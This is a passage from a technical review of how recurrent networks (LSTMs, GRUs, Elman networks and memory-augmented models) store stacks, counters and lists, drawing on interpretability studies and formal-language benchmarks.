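To push a bracket, the network sends it to every slot at once, but the input gate opens only at the first empty one. The network finds that slot using the previous output, which shows where the top of the stack was. To pop a bracket, the forget gate closes at the top slot and stays open at all the others. Large weights keep the gates very close to 0 or 1.

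An Elman network has no gates, so its version keeps the top of the stack in slot 1 and shifts the whole stack by one slot at every step. Pushing and popping require shifts in opposite directions, but the network has only one recurrent matrix. It therefore uses twice as many units to provide two areas for the stack, one of which is always empty. At each step it writes the pushed version to one area and the popped version to the other, and a strong negative input from the current symbol erases the unneeded version.

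If each slot had one unit for every type of bracket, the network would need on the order of $mk$ units. A binary code reduces $k$ to about $\log_2 k$, but it causes a problem when the network has to read the bracket out again. A weighted sum that looks for the code 0001 responds just as strongly to 1111. Hewitt and colleagues solve this by storing each code together with its opposite, so that 0001 becomes 0001 1110. A bracket's own code then always gives a higher sum than any other. The final totals are

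$$3m\lceil\log_2 k\rceil - m \;\text{ for an LSTM}, \qquad 6m\lceil\log_2 k\rceil - 2m \;\text{ for an Elman network}$$

In the earlier example, with 100,000 types and a depth of 3, an LSTM needs 150 units and an Elman network 300.

One cannot do much better, because there are $k^m$ possible stacks after $m$ opening brackets, and the network must have a different hidden state for each. A network with $d$ units of $p$ bits each has at most $2^{dp}$ states, so $d$ must be at least $(m \log_2 k)/p$.

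The construction shows only that suitable weights exist. Hewitt and colleagues also trained LSTMs of the sizes the theory suggests and tested them on strings longer than any in training. With enough data, the error in predicting brackets fell below 0.0001 for every combination of $k$ and $m$ they tried. When $k$ was large, the training strings contained only a tiny fraction of the possible stacks, but the networks handled stacks that did not appear in training.

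*Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) uses a later version of the task, with 30 types of bracket, a depth of 5, and 10,000 training strings of up to 40 symbols. There are about 25 million possible stacks, and the training strings can contain at most 400,000 of them, or 1.6%. A network that had learned a separate, unrelated state for each stack would have no basis for its predictions on stacks it hadn't seen. Success on unseen stacks is therefore good evidence that a network stores the brackets separately, even though the language is regular. It doesn't show that the network uses Hewitt's slots, since other arrangements could generalise in the same way.

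### Why training misses the exact solution

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, argue that the usual training objectives don't favour the solution that counts perfectly, so better training on those objectives may not remove the drift. They built a three-cell LSTM by hand, using weights of around 127 to saturate the gates, and showed that it gives the correct probabilities for $a^n b^n$ at any $n$. They then trained networks of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the starting weights and the methods for preventing overfitting.

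The best trained network learned from strings up to $n = 21$ and was correct up to $n = 72$. At 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. One of its cells was clearly counting, but its value fell short of the full count and dropped slightly below 0 near the end of the string. A leaking forget gate would have this effect, but Lan and colleagues did not establish what the other two cells contributed.

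The training strings were mostly short, because each had a 30% chance of stopping at every additional pair. Only about one string in 2,500 would have an $n$ of 22 or more, so an error on long strings barely raises the training loss. A network can get a lower training loss than the perfect solution by fitting accidents of the sample, such as a slight excess of strings with $n = 3$.

Penalties on large weights, which often reduce overfitting, make this problem worse. The perfect network needs large weights to saturate its gates. Smaller weights would reduce the penalty but let the count drift. Lan and colleagues compared the two networks under four objectives, where lower is better. The values are the lowest they found in the neighbourhood of each network:

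| Objective | Near the hand-built network | Near the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With a penalty on the sizes of the weights (L1) | 250 | 16.7 |
| With a penalty on their squares (L2) | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Minimum description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Only the last objective, minimum description length, is lowest for the correct network. It is the number of bits needed to write down the network plus the number needed to write down the data using the network's predictions. Each weight is written as a fraction, and simple fractions take fewer bits. In the coding scheme of Lan and colleagues, a weight of 127 takes 19 bits and a weight of 0.743 takes 43, whereas a penalty on weight size is larger for 127 than for 0.743.

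The comparison covers only small regions around particular networks, so other networks might count perfectly and also do well under the usual penalties, though Lan and colleagues think this unlikely. Nadine El-Naggar and colleagues had already proved, in a 2023 study of simple ReLU networks, that the weights for exact counting do not minimise the usual loss functions. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025), Abudy, Well and colleagues started training from perfect solutions. Training with L1, L2 or no penalty moved the networks away from those solutions, while training with minimum description length kept them. The drift in trained counters is therefore at least partly a result of the training objective.

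Gradient descent can't minimise description length directly, because the number of bits jumps when a weight changes slightly. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) used an evolutionary search instead. The search started with 125,000 random networks and repeatedly replaced weaker ones with altered copies of stronger ones. The alterations added or removed units as well as changing weights.

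The search used 500 strings with $n$ no higher than 22 and found a network that handles $a^n b^n$ perfectly. Its memory is a single unit that receives +2 for each a and −1 at every step, so it rises by 1 for each a and falls by 1 for each b. The network is small enough to be proved correct for every $n$. The search also found provably correct networks for $a^n b^n c^n$ and for one type of bracket. None of the Elman networks, GRUs and LSTMs that Lan and colleagues trained for comparison was perfect on any of these languages.

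The new objective only partly explains this success. The evolved networks could also use exact fractions as weights and units with no squashing function, so they could keep a count without drift. An LSTM would need infinitely large weights to do exactly the same.

With two types of bracket, the search failed to find a stack. It produced a network that ruled out the wrong symbols at 99.3% of steps, compared with 89.0% for the best ordinary network. Lan and colleagues had built a better network by hand, with 23 units and a shorter description length than the one the search found. They suggest that a stack may be useful only when it is complete, which would leave the search no partial version to improve. A search can refine a counter step by step, because even a counter that is slightly off improves predictions.

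### Tests with nearly correct strings

A network that rejects most wrong strings may not be counting at all. Dave and colleagues demonstrated this by training LSTMs on strings of up to 40 symbols and testing them on strings of 41 to 500 symbols, with three kinds of wrong strings. They also tested LSTMs whose recurrent weights stayed at their random starting values, so that only the final classifier learned anything. These are the average accuracies over ten runs for $a^n b^n c^n$:

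| Wrong strings | Fully trained LSTM | LSTM with random recurrent weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random symbols | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Correct strings with up to a quarter of their length edited | 90.2% | 78.6% |
| Right order but slightly wrong counts | 74.4% | 74.5% |

A network with random recurrent weights, which has not learned to count, scored 93.1% on the easiest test, so a high score on that test is weak evidence of counting. On the hardest test, training the recurrent weights made no difference to the average score, although the best of the trained LSTMs reached 87.5%.

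Dave and colleagues give two reasons for the failures. The classifier receives the count only after it passes through tanh, which hides small differences between large counts. The count inside the LSTM also tends to collapse. In a network trained on one type of bracket, a cell counted a run of opening brackets correctly but lost the count when a closing bracket arrived. They conclude that recurrent networks mainly operate as state machines.

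I think this conclusion goes too far. Weiss and colleagues' LSTM was 98.6% accurate on $a^n b^n c^n$ strings with counts off by two at most, and two of its cells visibly counted. It had trained on values of $n$ up to 50, while a string of 40 symbols allows an $n$ of at most 13. With such short strings, a cell that loses a few percent of its count may still do well in training, so training does little to correct the error. Dave and colleagues' results do show that short training strings and easy wrong strings can hide the lack of a reliable counter.

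Butoi and colleagues used a more varied test. Their benchmark, FLaRe, also trains on strings of up to 40 symbols and tests on strings of up to 500. Half of the wrong strings are random, and the other half are correct strings with a few random edits. The table gives the highest accuracy among 40 networks of each type:

| Language | What it requires | Elman network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types of bracket, at most three deep | A small stack | 100% | 98% |
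| More 1s than 0s | A counter | 95% | 100% |
| A string, a marker, and the string reversed | An unlimited stack | 95% | 95% |
| A string followed directly by its reverse | An unlimited stack, and finding the middle | 81% | 88% |

The first two results agree with the theory. Both architectures can handle the brackets, which form a regular language, and only the LSTM is perfect at the task that needs a counter. The average network did less well. When the validation strings were no longer than the training strings, Elman networks averaged 95% on the brackets and LSTMs averaged 91%.

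A counter could explain most of the 95% score on marked reversal, even though the score suggests near success with a stack. Without remembering any symbols, a network could check only whether the parts before and after the marker have the same length. It would accept every correct string, which is half of the test, and reject almost all the random strings, which are another quarter. The last quarter consists of strings with a single edit. An inserted or deleted symbol makes the lengths unequal, so the network would typically wrongly accept only strings in which one bit has replaced another. These make up at most about a third of the strings with a single edit, so the network would probably score above 90%.

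## How does a recurrent network store a list of items?

A recurrent network that learns to repeat short lists usually stores the items separately, so an experimenter can replace one item and leave the rest intact. Networks with plenty of units tend to give each position in the list its own part of the hidden state. Very small networks may store all the items in the same units, at different magnitudes. The evidence is better for lists than for brackets, partly because counting doesn't help a network repeat a list, and partly because researchers have changed individual stored items and observed what the network did next.

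### Repeating up to nine tokens

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs with between 48 and 1,024 units to repeat lists of tokens. The network reads one to nine random tokens, drawn from a set of 30, and then a marker. It then has to output the list in its original order, receiving each token it produces as its next input. They trained the networks on a million lists and tested them on 5,000 others. GRUs with 48 and 64 units repeated 95% and 97% of the test lists without mistakes, and those with 128 units or more repeated practically all of them.

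Because the lists have a maximum length, a finite-state machine can do this. As with copying strings of bits, it needs a separate state for every list it might have read:

$$30 + 30^2 + \dots + 30^9 \approx 2 \times 10^{13}$$

That is about 44 bits, so even the GRU with 48 units needs to store less than one bit per unit. The training lists average five tokens, so together they cover at most about five million of these states, or one in four million. If the states were unrelated, learning these would not help the network with lists missing from the training data, just as with unseen stacks of brackets. Calling these GRUs finite-state machines is therefore correct but doesn't explain how they succeed.

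### One part of the state for each position

To find out where a network keeps each token, Csordás and colleagues copied parts of one hidden state into another. Suppose the network reads P R Q T on one run and K S M V on another. If each position has its own part of the state, replacing the parts for positions 1 and 3 in the first run's state with those from the second should make the network output K R M T, a list it never read.

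The parts need not coincide with individual units, so the researchers trained a search to find them. It learns a rotation $R$ of the hidden state and assigns each rotated coordinate to at most one position in the list. Let $m$ be 1 for the coordinates that belong to the chosen positions and 0 for all others. The transplanted state is then

$$h' = R^\top\big(m \circ R\,h_{\text{source}} + (1-m)\circ R\,h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

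The GRU's weights stay frozen, and a transplant counts as a success only if every token of the output is right. This is a more demanding test than training a decoder to read the tokens from the hidden state, because a decoder can pick up information that the network never uses.

The table shows the share of lists that each network repeated correctly, followed by the success rates of three kinds of replacement.

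| Units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists repeated correctly | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Transplanting single positions | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Transplanting pairs of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Replacing a token at its magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The two largest networks have an internal slot for each position. Their gates show how the slots fill up. Let $z_t = 1 - g_t$ be the share of its old value that a GRU unit replaces. In the network with 1,024 units, $z_t$ starts high for every unit and then drops sharply to nearly 0, at a point in the list that differs from unit to unit. From then on the unit is frozen. In simplified form, with three groups of units and the list K R M:

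| Token read | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | K, then freezes | K | K |
| R | K | R, then freezes | R |
| M | K | R | M, then freezes |

Each group takes in every new token until its gates close, then keeps the last one. In the LSTM stack described earlier, by contrast, the gates stay closed except at the first empty slot.

At 256 units, the transplants worked much better for pairs of neighbouring tokens than for single tokens. Such a network seems to store "K, then R" and "R, then M". Because it receives its own output, it can match the token it has just produced to the first member of a pair and output the second, which is in effect associative recall with the previous token as the key. Pairs can't be the whole mechanism, however, because a token that occurs twice has two successors, and about 74% of random nine-token lists contain a repeated token. The largest networks'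 perfect scores on pairs don't show that they store pairs, since any network with a slot for each position will also pass that test.

### Storing items at different magnitudes

Neither kind of transplant worked in the smallest networks. In a GRU with 64 units, Csordás and colleagues saw all the gates close gradually and at the same time. This suggested that each token has a fixed direction in the hidden state, and that the size of the vector along that direction depends on the token's position in the list.

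They built a toy network to show how this works. It adds the first token's vector at full size, the second at 0.4 times that size, the third at 0.16 times, and so on. To recall the list, it outputs whichever token is largest, receives that token as input, and subtracts it. Here it repeats the list C A C:

| State | Amount of A | Amount of C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reading the list | 0.40 | 1.16 | C |
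| After subtracting C at size 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 | A |
| After subtracting A at size 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | C |

The factor has to be below 0.5 so that the later tokens together can never outweigh the one due next. With a factor of 0.4, they add up to at most about 0.67 times its size, since 0.4/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.67. Csordás and colleagues call these encodings "onion representations" because each output peels off a layer. The toy network reached perfect accuracy in all five training runs, in which only the token vectors and the output layer could change.

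A GRU can produce the same sizes with its gates. If we ignore the effect of the old state on the candidate, the share of token $j$ in the final state after $L$ tokens is

$$s_j = z_j \prod_{k=j+1}^{L} (1 - z_k)$$

Compare gates that stay half open with gates that close step by step:

| Token | $z$, constant | Final share | $z$, closing | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
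| 2 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

If the gates are constant, the latest token is stored at the largest magnitude, so the list would be easiest for the network to recall backwards. If the gates close at the right rate, the first token has the largest magnitude, and each later token has 0.4 times the magnitude of the one before.

To test the idea on the trained GRUs, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector $E$ for each token and a scale $s_j$ for each position (its main component shrinks or grows exponentially with $j$). They then replaced a token by adding the difference between the new one and the old one at that scale:

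$$h' = h + s_j \circ (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}})$$

The GRUs then output the list with the new token in place 83% of the time with 48 units and 87% of the time with 64. When the researchers held constant the parameters that let the scale adapt to the position, accuracy fell to 21%.

This code resembles Siegelmann and Sontag's stack, which also stores a whole sequence in the same numbers at finer and finer scales. The stack keeps its newest symbol at the largest scale, but the GRU keeps its oldest token there, so the GRU has a queue. Numerical precision limits how much either can store. With a factor of 0.4, the ninth token is scaled to about 0.0007, while neighbouring bfloat16 numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so a single unit of this kind would lose the last few tokens. The trained networks still worked well in bfloat16, and Csordás and colleagues suggest that storing the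 same list in many units may make up for the rounding.

No part of the state is a slot that holds only the third token, and the network can't reach that token without first removing the two before it. An experimenter can change one token and leave the others alone, but only by knowing which token is there and subtracting it. Decoders trained on the GRUs with 64 units had the same difficulty. A linear decoder that had to read the whole list at once got 1% of lists right, and a nonlinear one got 4%. A second GRU got 25% without feedback and 98% when it received each of its outputs as input. Csordás and colleagues accept that the code suits recall in forward or reverse order and can't provide general storage with access in any order.

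Csordás and colleagues attribute the magnitude code in small networks to crowding. Separate slots require 30 × 9 = 270 distinguishable directions, one for each token at each position, which is a lot for 64 units. The magnitude code needs only 30. But crowding can't be the whole reason, because they also trained 64-unit GRUs that received a blank input instead of their own output, and these repeated the lists perfectly using linear codes, mostly for pairs. The magnitude code also depends on feeding the output back in, because otherwise the network has no token to subtract.

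### Moving the items along

A recurrent network that keeps each list position in a fixed slot has to read from a different slot at every output step. Alternatively, the network can shift the items between slots so that the next one to output is always in the same slot. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* points out that these relative slots need only one set of output weights.

In *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (2023) worked out a circuit of this kind for Elman networks. In their tasks, the network reads $s$ vectors of +1s and −1s and then runs without input. At each later step, it must output a fixed linear function of the previous $s$ vectors. The simplest such function returns the vector from $s$ steps ago, which makes the network repeat the list endlessly.

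The circuit divides the hidden state into $s$ subspaces, which Karuvally and colleagues call variable memories. At every update, the content of each subspace moves to the one before it, and the last receives the newly computed vector, which the network also uses to produce its output. The weights contain only the rule for moving and combining contents, so the same weights work for any list.

The simplest physical picture of this is a wave. Keller, Welling and colleagues (2023), in *Traveling Waves Encode the Recent Past and Enhance Sequence Learning*, arranged the hidden units in rings and set the starting weights so that each unit passes its value to its neighbour at every step. New input enters at one unit. If the numbers 5, 2 and 7 arrive in turn, a ring of four units goes through these states:

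$$(5,0,0,0) \;\to\; (2,5,0,0) \;\to\; (7,2,5,0)$$

This is a shift register, in which a number's position shows how long ago it arrived. In a network whose units initially keep their values, the three numbers would add up to 14 in one unit, and their order would be lost.

Keller and colleagues compared the two designs on a copying task with ten symbols, each from a set of eight, and a delay before recall. The wave network had six rings of 100 units. It still copied the symbols correctly after a delay of 480 steps, long enough for a pattern moving one unit per step to go round its ring almost five times. The comparison network, with about as many units and far more weights, became unreliable at delays of more than about ten steps. Keller and colleagues had built the waves into their network, so this result shows what a shift register is useful for but is little evidence of what ordinary training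 finds. However, when they started from random connections within the rings, waves developed during training.

On a grid, which item comes next depends on the direction of movement. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2025), in *A tale of two algorithms*, therefore describe working memory as a set of "activity slots", with actions controlling how contents move between them. If an animal steps east, the contents of the slot for "one place to the east" move into the slot for "here", and the other contents shift accordingly. The researchers also prove that this method is mathematically equivalent to storing memories in synapses, the connections between neurons.

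A simple case shows why. Let $x_j$ be the item at position $j$, and let $p_j$ be a vector that is 1 at entry $j$ and 0 elsewhere. A matrix of connections can store the whole list:

$$M = \sum_j x_j\, p_j^\top, \qquad M p_j = x_j$$

To reach the next item, one moves the pointer with a shift matrix $S$, so that $p_{j+1} = S p_j$. But

$$M\,(S p_j) = (M S)\, p_j$$

On the left, the pointer moves across the memory, whose contents stay in place. On the right, the contents shift by one column past a stationary pointer, as in activity slots. The left-hand version needs connections that change whenever there is something new to remember, and Whittington and colleagues relate it to the hippocampus. The right-hand version needs only changing activity, which they relate to the prefrontal cortex. An ordinary recurrent network has fixed weights after training, so it has to use activity, though some newer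 layers keep a matrix like $M$ in their hidden state.

*How to build cognitive maps* (Whittington, 2024) describes a test of the theory on trained recurrent networks, using four tasks: recalling a list, reporting the item seen a certain number of steps ago, navigating a line, and navigating a grid. The theory predicts what each slot should contain at every step, and decoders could recover those contents from the hidden states. Decoding is weaker evidence than a transplant, for the reason given earlier, but this test covers more kinds of task.

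A network may also move an item only when it needs that item. Piwek, Stokes and Summerfield (2023), in *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity*, trained 30 networks to remember two colours shown at different locations. After a delay, a cue indicated which colour to report after a second delay. Before the cue, the colours from the two locations lay in roughly perpendicular planes. *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables* (2021) found a similar arrangement in networks that remembered the orientations of two lines.

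After the cue, the planes for the cued colours were nearly parallel, with a mean angle of about 6°, and the same linear decoder could read the colour from either location. The networks typically made the planes parallel by rotating one and leaving the other in place. They also kept the uncued colour, although it was no longer needed, and decoders could still distinguish uncued colours 98% of the time. The parallel arrangement developed only if the network had to hold the cued colour for several steps before reporting it, so it may protect the colour as much as make it readable.

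Besides rotating its hidden space, a network could stretch it at each step of recall, so that the item due next has the largest effect on the output through fixed weights. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) considers this mechanism, and its experiments on remembered sequences support a role for such warping.

### Different solutions to one task

Networks of the same design can store lists in different ways. Wang, Fusi and Stachenfeld (2025), in *Brain-like Slot Representation for Sequence Working Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained standard networks to recall sequences in order and obtained two types. One kept each item in a fixed slot, and the other kept items in subspaces that changed over time. Both learned the task. On sequence lengths that were not used in training, the networks with fixed slots still recalled the items correctly,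 while the others put them in the wrong order.

The errors make sense if the meaning of a subspace depends on how much time has passed. Suppose a network has learned where item 2 will be after four steps and after six, but has never had to retrieve it after seven. The item may still be in the hidden state, but the network reads from the wrong subspace. Fixed slots avoid this problem if there are enough for all the items, because item 2 stays in the same slot however many items follow.

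Recurrent networks can store even a single item in more than one way. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) reports on over 35,000 trained networks. Some held the item in a region where the hidden state hardly moves, while others moved the state around a closed loop. Adding a short period after the response changed which mechanism was more common.

Some apparent disagreement comes from different uses of the word "slot". In psychology's slot models, working memory has a fixed number of places, while in resource models all items share a limited capacity. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) finds that networks separate successive objects into "chronological memory subspaces" and interprets its results as support for resource models. These results are compatible with internal slots in the sense used here, which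 requires only that one can change each item separately and doesn't limit the number of slots.

### Could the search create the slots it finds?

A flexible enough method may find slots even if the network doesn't use them. The rotation for a GRU with 1,024 units is a matrix of about a million numbers, trained only to make transplants work. It may steer the network in a way unrelated to how the network normally stores a list.

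Transplants into the smallest GRUs are some evidence against this, because the same search failed there almost completely. In 64-unit GRUs trained without feedback, the search succeeded on pairs 95% of the time, compared with 1% in GRUs of the same size trained with feedback. A 64-dimensional rotation is therefore large enough to find linear storage, so its size alone does not explain the failure. The researchers also tested the transplants on lists that they had not used to train the search.

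The magnitude-based method is much less selective. It worked 94–95% of the time on the two largest GRUs, which have a linear slot for each position, so a high score doesn't establish that a network uses magnitudes. Csordás and colleagues think the method works on these GRUs because the gates of all their networks close in order as the list goes on. If the method can choose a different rate of decay for each unit, it can approximate a sharp closing well enough. It worked only 41% of the time on the 64-unit networks without feedback. The evidence that the smallest GRUs use magnitudes is the high score together with the failure of the linear search, the gradual closing of the gates and the need to decode the tokens one at a time.

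Other evidence doesn't involve a search. Wang and colleagues identified a simple circuit in the network's weights for the fixed slots, and the difference between fixed and changing subspaces matched a difference in behaviour at new lengths. Karuvally and colleagues compared the eigenvalues of the trained recurrent weights with those of their circuit. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches or rotates certain directions. They stay the same under any change of coordinates, so the comparison doesn't require knowing where the slots are. If the network has to repeat a list of four items, for instance, four updates must bring every item back to where it began, so the eigenvalues must satisfy $\lambda^4 = 1$. The solutions are 1, $i$, −1 and $-i$, at angles of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°.

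The average error in these angles was less than one degree when the trained weights had the same rank as the circuit. When the ranks differed, the angles could not be compared. This happened mostly in networks that had learned the task poorly, but one group of 64-unit networks reached 97% accuracy with a lower rank than predicted. Karuvally and colleagues think these networks stored the items in fewer dimensions than the circuit uses.

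The close match, however, mainly shows that the trained networks solve the task in a nearly linear way, because any linear network that solves it must have such slots. Suppose a linear network can repeat every list of $s$ items without further input. Its hidden state determines the item it will output in one step, the item after that, and so on, and each of these is a linear function of the state. After an update, the item that was two steps away is one step away. These functions therefore define $s$ slots whose contents move along by one place, whatever the individual weights are, and the network must have the predicted eigenvalues. The smallest GRUs can do without the slots because picking out the largest token and subtracting it is not a linear operation.

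## What changes when a network is given a separate memory?

A separate memory can grow with the input while the part of the network that controls it stays the same size. Networks with a trainable stack or tape can reverse strings more than ten times as long as any they were trained on, which Elman networks and LSTMs trained in the same way cannot. But networks do not always learn to use the memory.

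A memory-augmented network has a controller and a separate memory, like a counter machine or a stack machine, but its controller is usually a small recurrent network instead of a finite-state machine. An LSTM that stores brackets in slots inside its hidden state needs more units, and therefore new weights, to hold a deeper stack. If the memory is external, an engineer can add storage after training without changing the controller.

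### A stack that gradient descent can train

Gradient descent cannot train an ordinary stack directly, as explained earlier. Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, solved this by carrying out all the operations at once, in proportions that the controller chooses. Their network is known as the Stack-RNN. At each step, the controller outputs three positive numbers that add up to 1, for push, pop and no-op (leaving the stack unchanged). The new stack is the average of the three possible results, weighted by these numbers. If $s[0]$ is the top of the stack and $v$ is the value to push, then

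$$s_t[0] = a_{\text{push}}\,v + a_{\text{pop}}\,s_{t-1}[1] + a_{\text{no-op}}\,s_{t-1}[0]$$

$$s_t[i] = a_{\text{push}}\,s_{t-1}[i-1] + a_{\text{pop}}\,s_{t-1}[i+1] + a_{\text{no-op}}\,s_{t-1}[i] \quad (i > 0)$$

For example, suppose the stack holds 0, 1, 1, 0 from top to bottom and the value to push is 1:

| Operation | Proportion | Top | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
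| Pop | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No-op | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Result | | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A slightly different proportion gives a slightly different stack, as gradient descent requires. But it also causes the drift described earlier. The second value should be 0 after a push but is now 0.2. Joulin and Mikolov therefore rounded the controller's choices at test time. On strings of the form $a^n b^m c^{n+m}$, this raised the share of lengths handled correctly from 43% to 100%.

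The networks were trained on counts below 20 and tested on counts up to 60, with the controller's own recurrent connections removed so that the stacks were the only memory. One network with two stacks learned $a^n b^{2n}$. Its first stack grows with each a and shrinks with each b, so it runs out halfway through the b's. The second stack stores a distinctive value near the start of the b's and grows on top of it until the first stack runs out. It then shrinks, and when the distinctive value is back on top, the network predicts the start of a new string.

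LSTMs also did well on most of these counting patterns, but they failed to generalise when they had to remember a string of symbols and reproduce it in reverse. The Stack-RNN learned this task.

### Reading and writing at an address

Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, gave the controller a memory that it can read at any location. The memory is a table with $N$ rows, each holding a vector $M(i)$. The controller spreads its attention over the rows with weights $w(i)$ that add up to 1, and it reads the weighted average

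$$r = \sum_i w(i)\, M(i)$$

To write, it first erases and then adds, using an erase vector $e$ and an add vector $a$:

$$M_t(i) = M_{t-1}(i) \circ \big(1 - w(i)\,e\big) + w(i)\,a$$

If all the weight is on one row and every entry of $e$ is 1, the new vector replaces the old contents of that row and nothing else changes. The controller sets the weights in four stages:

1. It outputs a key, and rows whose contents resemble the key get more weight. A strength parameter controls how strongly the best match dominates.
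2. A gate blends these weights with the ones from the previous step. When the gate is fully closed, the content search has no effect and the head stays where it was.
3. A shift moves the weights along by one row in either direction, or leaves them in place.
4. Raising each weight to a power and rescaling sharpens the result.

The last stage is necessary because shifts blur the weights. If each shift moves 80% of the weight to the intended row and 10% to the row on each side, only 66% is on the intended row after two shifts. Cubing the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.002, 0.996 and 0.002.

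Graves and colleagues trained the network to copy sequences of 1 to 20 random vectors. It wrote each vector to the next row of memory, returned to the first row when the input ended, and read the rows in order. This also worked on longer sequences, with few mistakes up to length 50. At length 120, the network repeated one vector, which shifted all the later ones by one place. An LSTM without external memory copied sequences of up to 20 vectors almost perfectly but got rapidly worse on longer ones.

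In the associative recall task, the network read several items, then saw one of them again and had to output the item that had followed it. After each item, the network stored a compressed version in a separate row of memory. When the query arrived, the network compressed it the same way, found the row whose content matched, and moved one row along to find the next item. Networks trained on at most six items were nearly perfect with twelve if the controller had no recurrent state of its own. An LSTM controller learned the task more slowly.

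### Fifteen tasks and five kinds of network

The most extensive comparison is by Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks, sorted by the kind of machine each requires. The models trained on sequences of 1 to 40 symbols, generated fresh throughout training, and were tested on sequences of 41 to 500. The study's Tape-RNN, a simpler relative of the Neural Turing Machine, has a controller that blends writing, moving and jumping the way a Stack-RNN blends pushing and popping.

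The table gives the percentage of output symbols that the best model of each type predicted correctly on the test lengths. Guessing gives about 50%, or 20% where there are five possible answers. Delétang and colleagues count 90% or more as successful generalisation.

| Task | Requires | Elman network | LSTM | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare first and last symbol | Finite states | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
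| Arithmetic modulo 5 | Finite states | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 24 |
| Parity | Finite states | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52 |
| Track a position on a ring of five | Finite states | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 62 |
| Carry out pushes and pops | Stack | 56 | 59 | 100 | 100 | 58 |
| Reverse a string | Stack | 62 | 61 | 100 | 100 | 62 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 with brackets | Stack | 41 | 59 | 96 | 95 | 33 |
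| Solve an equation modulo 5 | Stack | 51 | 68 | 56 | 64 | 26 |
| Duplicate a string | Tape | 50 | 58 | 53 | 100 | 53 |
| Find the missing symbol in a duplicate | Tape | 52 | 54 | 55 | 100 | 56 |
| Output odd positions, then even ones | Tape | 51 | 56 | 52 | 100 | 53 |
| Binary addition | Tape | 50 | 56 | 53 | 100 | 54 |
| Binary multiplication | Tape | 50 | 53 | 53 | 59 | 52 |
| Integer square root | Tape | 54 | 58 | 57 | 58 | 52 |
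| Sort symbols of five kinds | Tape or counters | 28 | 99 | 78 | 71 | 92 |

Elman networks generalised on the four finite-state tasks, Stack-RNNs on seven tasks and Tape-RNNs on eleven. LSTMs generalised on the four finite-state tasks too, and their only other task was sorting, which needs just one counter for each kind of symbol. Transformers generalised on two tasks, at opposite ends of the table.

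The failures have several causes. Multiplication takes more steps than there are input symbols, so probably none of these networks could do it, whatever their memory. To solve an equation, a network has to track the result for every possible value of the unknown, because the right-hand side comes last.

These are also the scores of the best models, and the average Tape-RNN scored 90% on duplication but only 74% on addition and 66% on the missing symbol. Its design also gave it some help. One of its actions jumps by exactly the length of the input, so it did not have to learn how to find the start of the string, and some versions received extra steps before they had to answer. On duplication, one network blended this jump with staying in place, which put a second copy of the whole string on the tape in a single step, something an ordinary Turing machine cannot do.

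Delétang and colleagues also looked at how the networks used their memory. When reversing a string, the Stack-RNN pushed every symbol until the input ended and then popped them all. In arithmetic with brackets, it pushed the intermediate result at each opening bracket and retrieved it at the closing one. For parity, it never pushed anything, and the controller alone behaved as a finite-state machine.

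### Why success in training can fail on longer inputs

The transformers failed on most tasks even though they had enough capacity to fit the training data. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to how transformers represent position. Each symbol carries a code for its place in the sequence, and beyond length 40 the codes take values that never occurred in training. In the ring task, a transformer also computed the frequency of each kind of move instead of counting the moves. One extra move changes a frequency by about 1/20 in a sequence of 20 moves but by only about 1/500 in a sequence of 500, so the answers become harder to tell apart in longer sequences.

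*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) states the general problem as a theorem. A network can reverse a string by storing each symbol under its position, but training on strings of up to 40 symbols doesn't determine what it does at position 41. Another network can therefore agree with it on every training string and differ on longer ones. A second method uses a counter that goes up with each symbol read and down with each symbol produced. The network retrieves what it stored when the counter last had its current value, but it never reads the value itself. Its action depends only on whether it is reading or answering, the current symbol, and the symbol it retrieves. For binary strings that makes eight combinations, all of which occur by length 2. Longer strings add no new combinations, so a network that uses this method and handles all eight correctly will reverse any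 string that fits in its memory.

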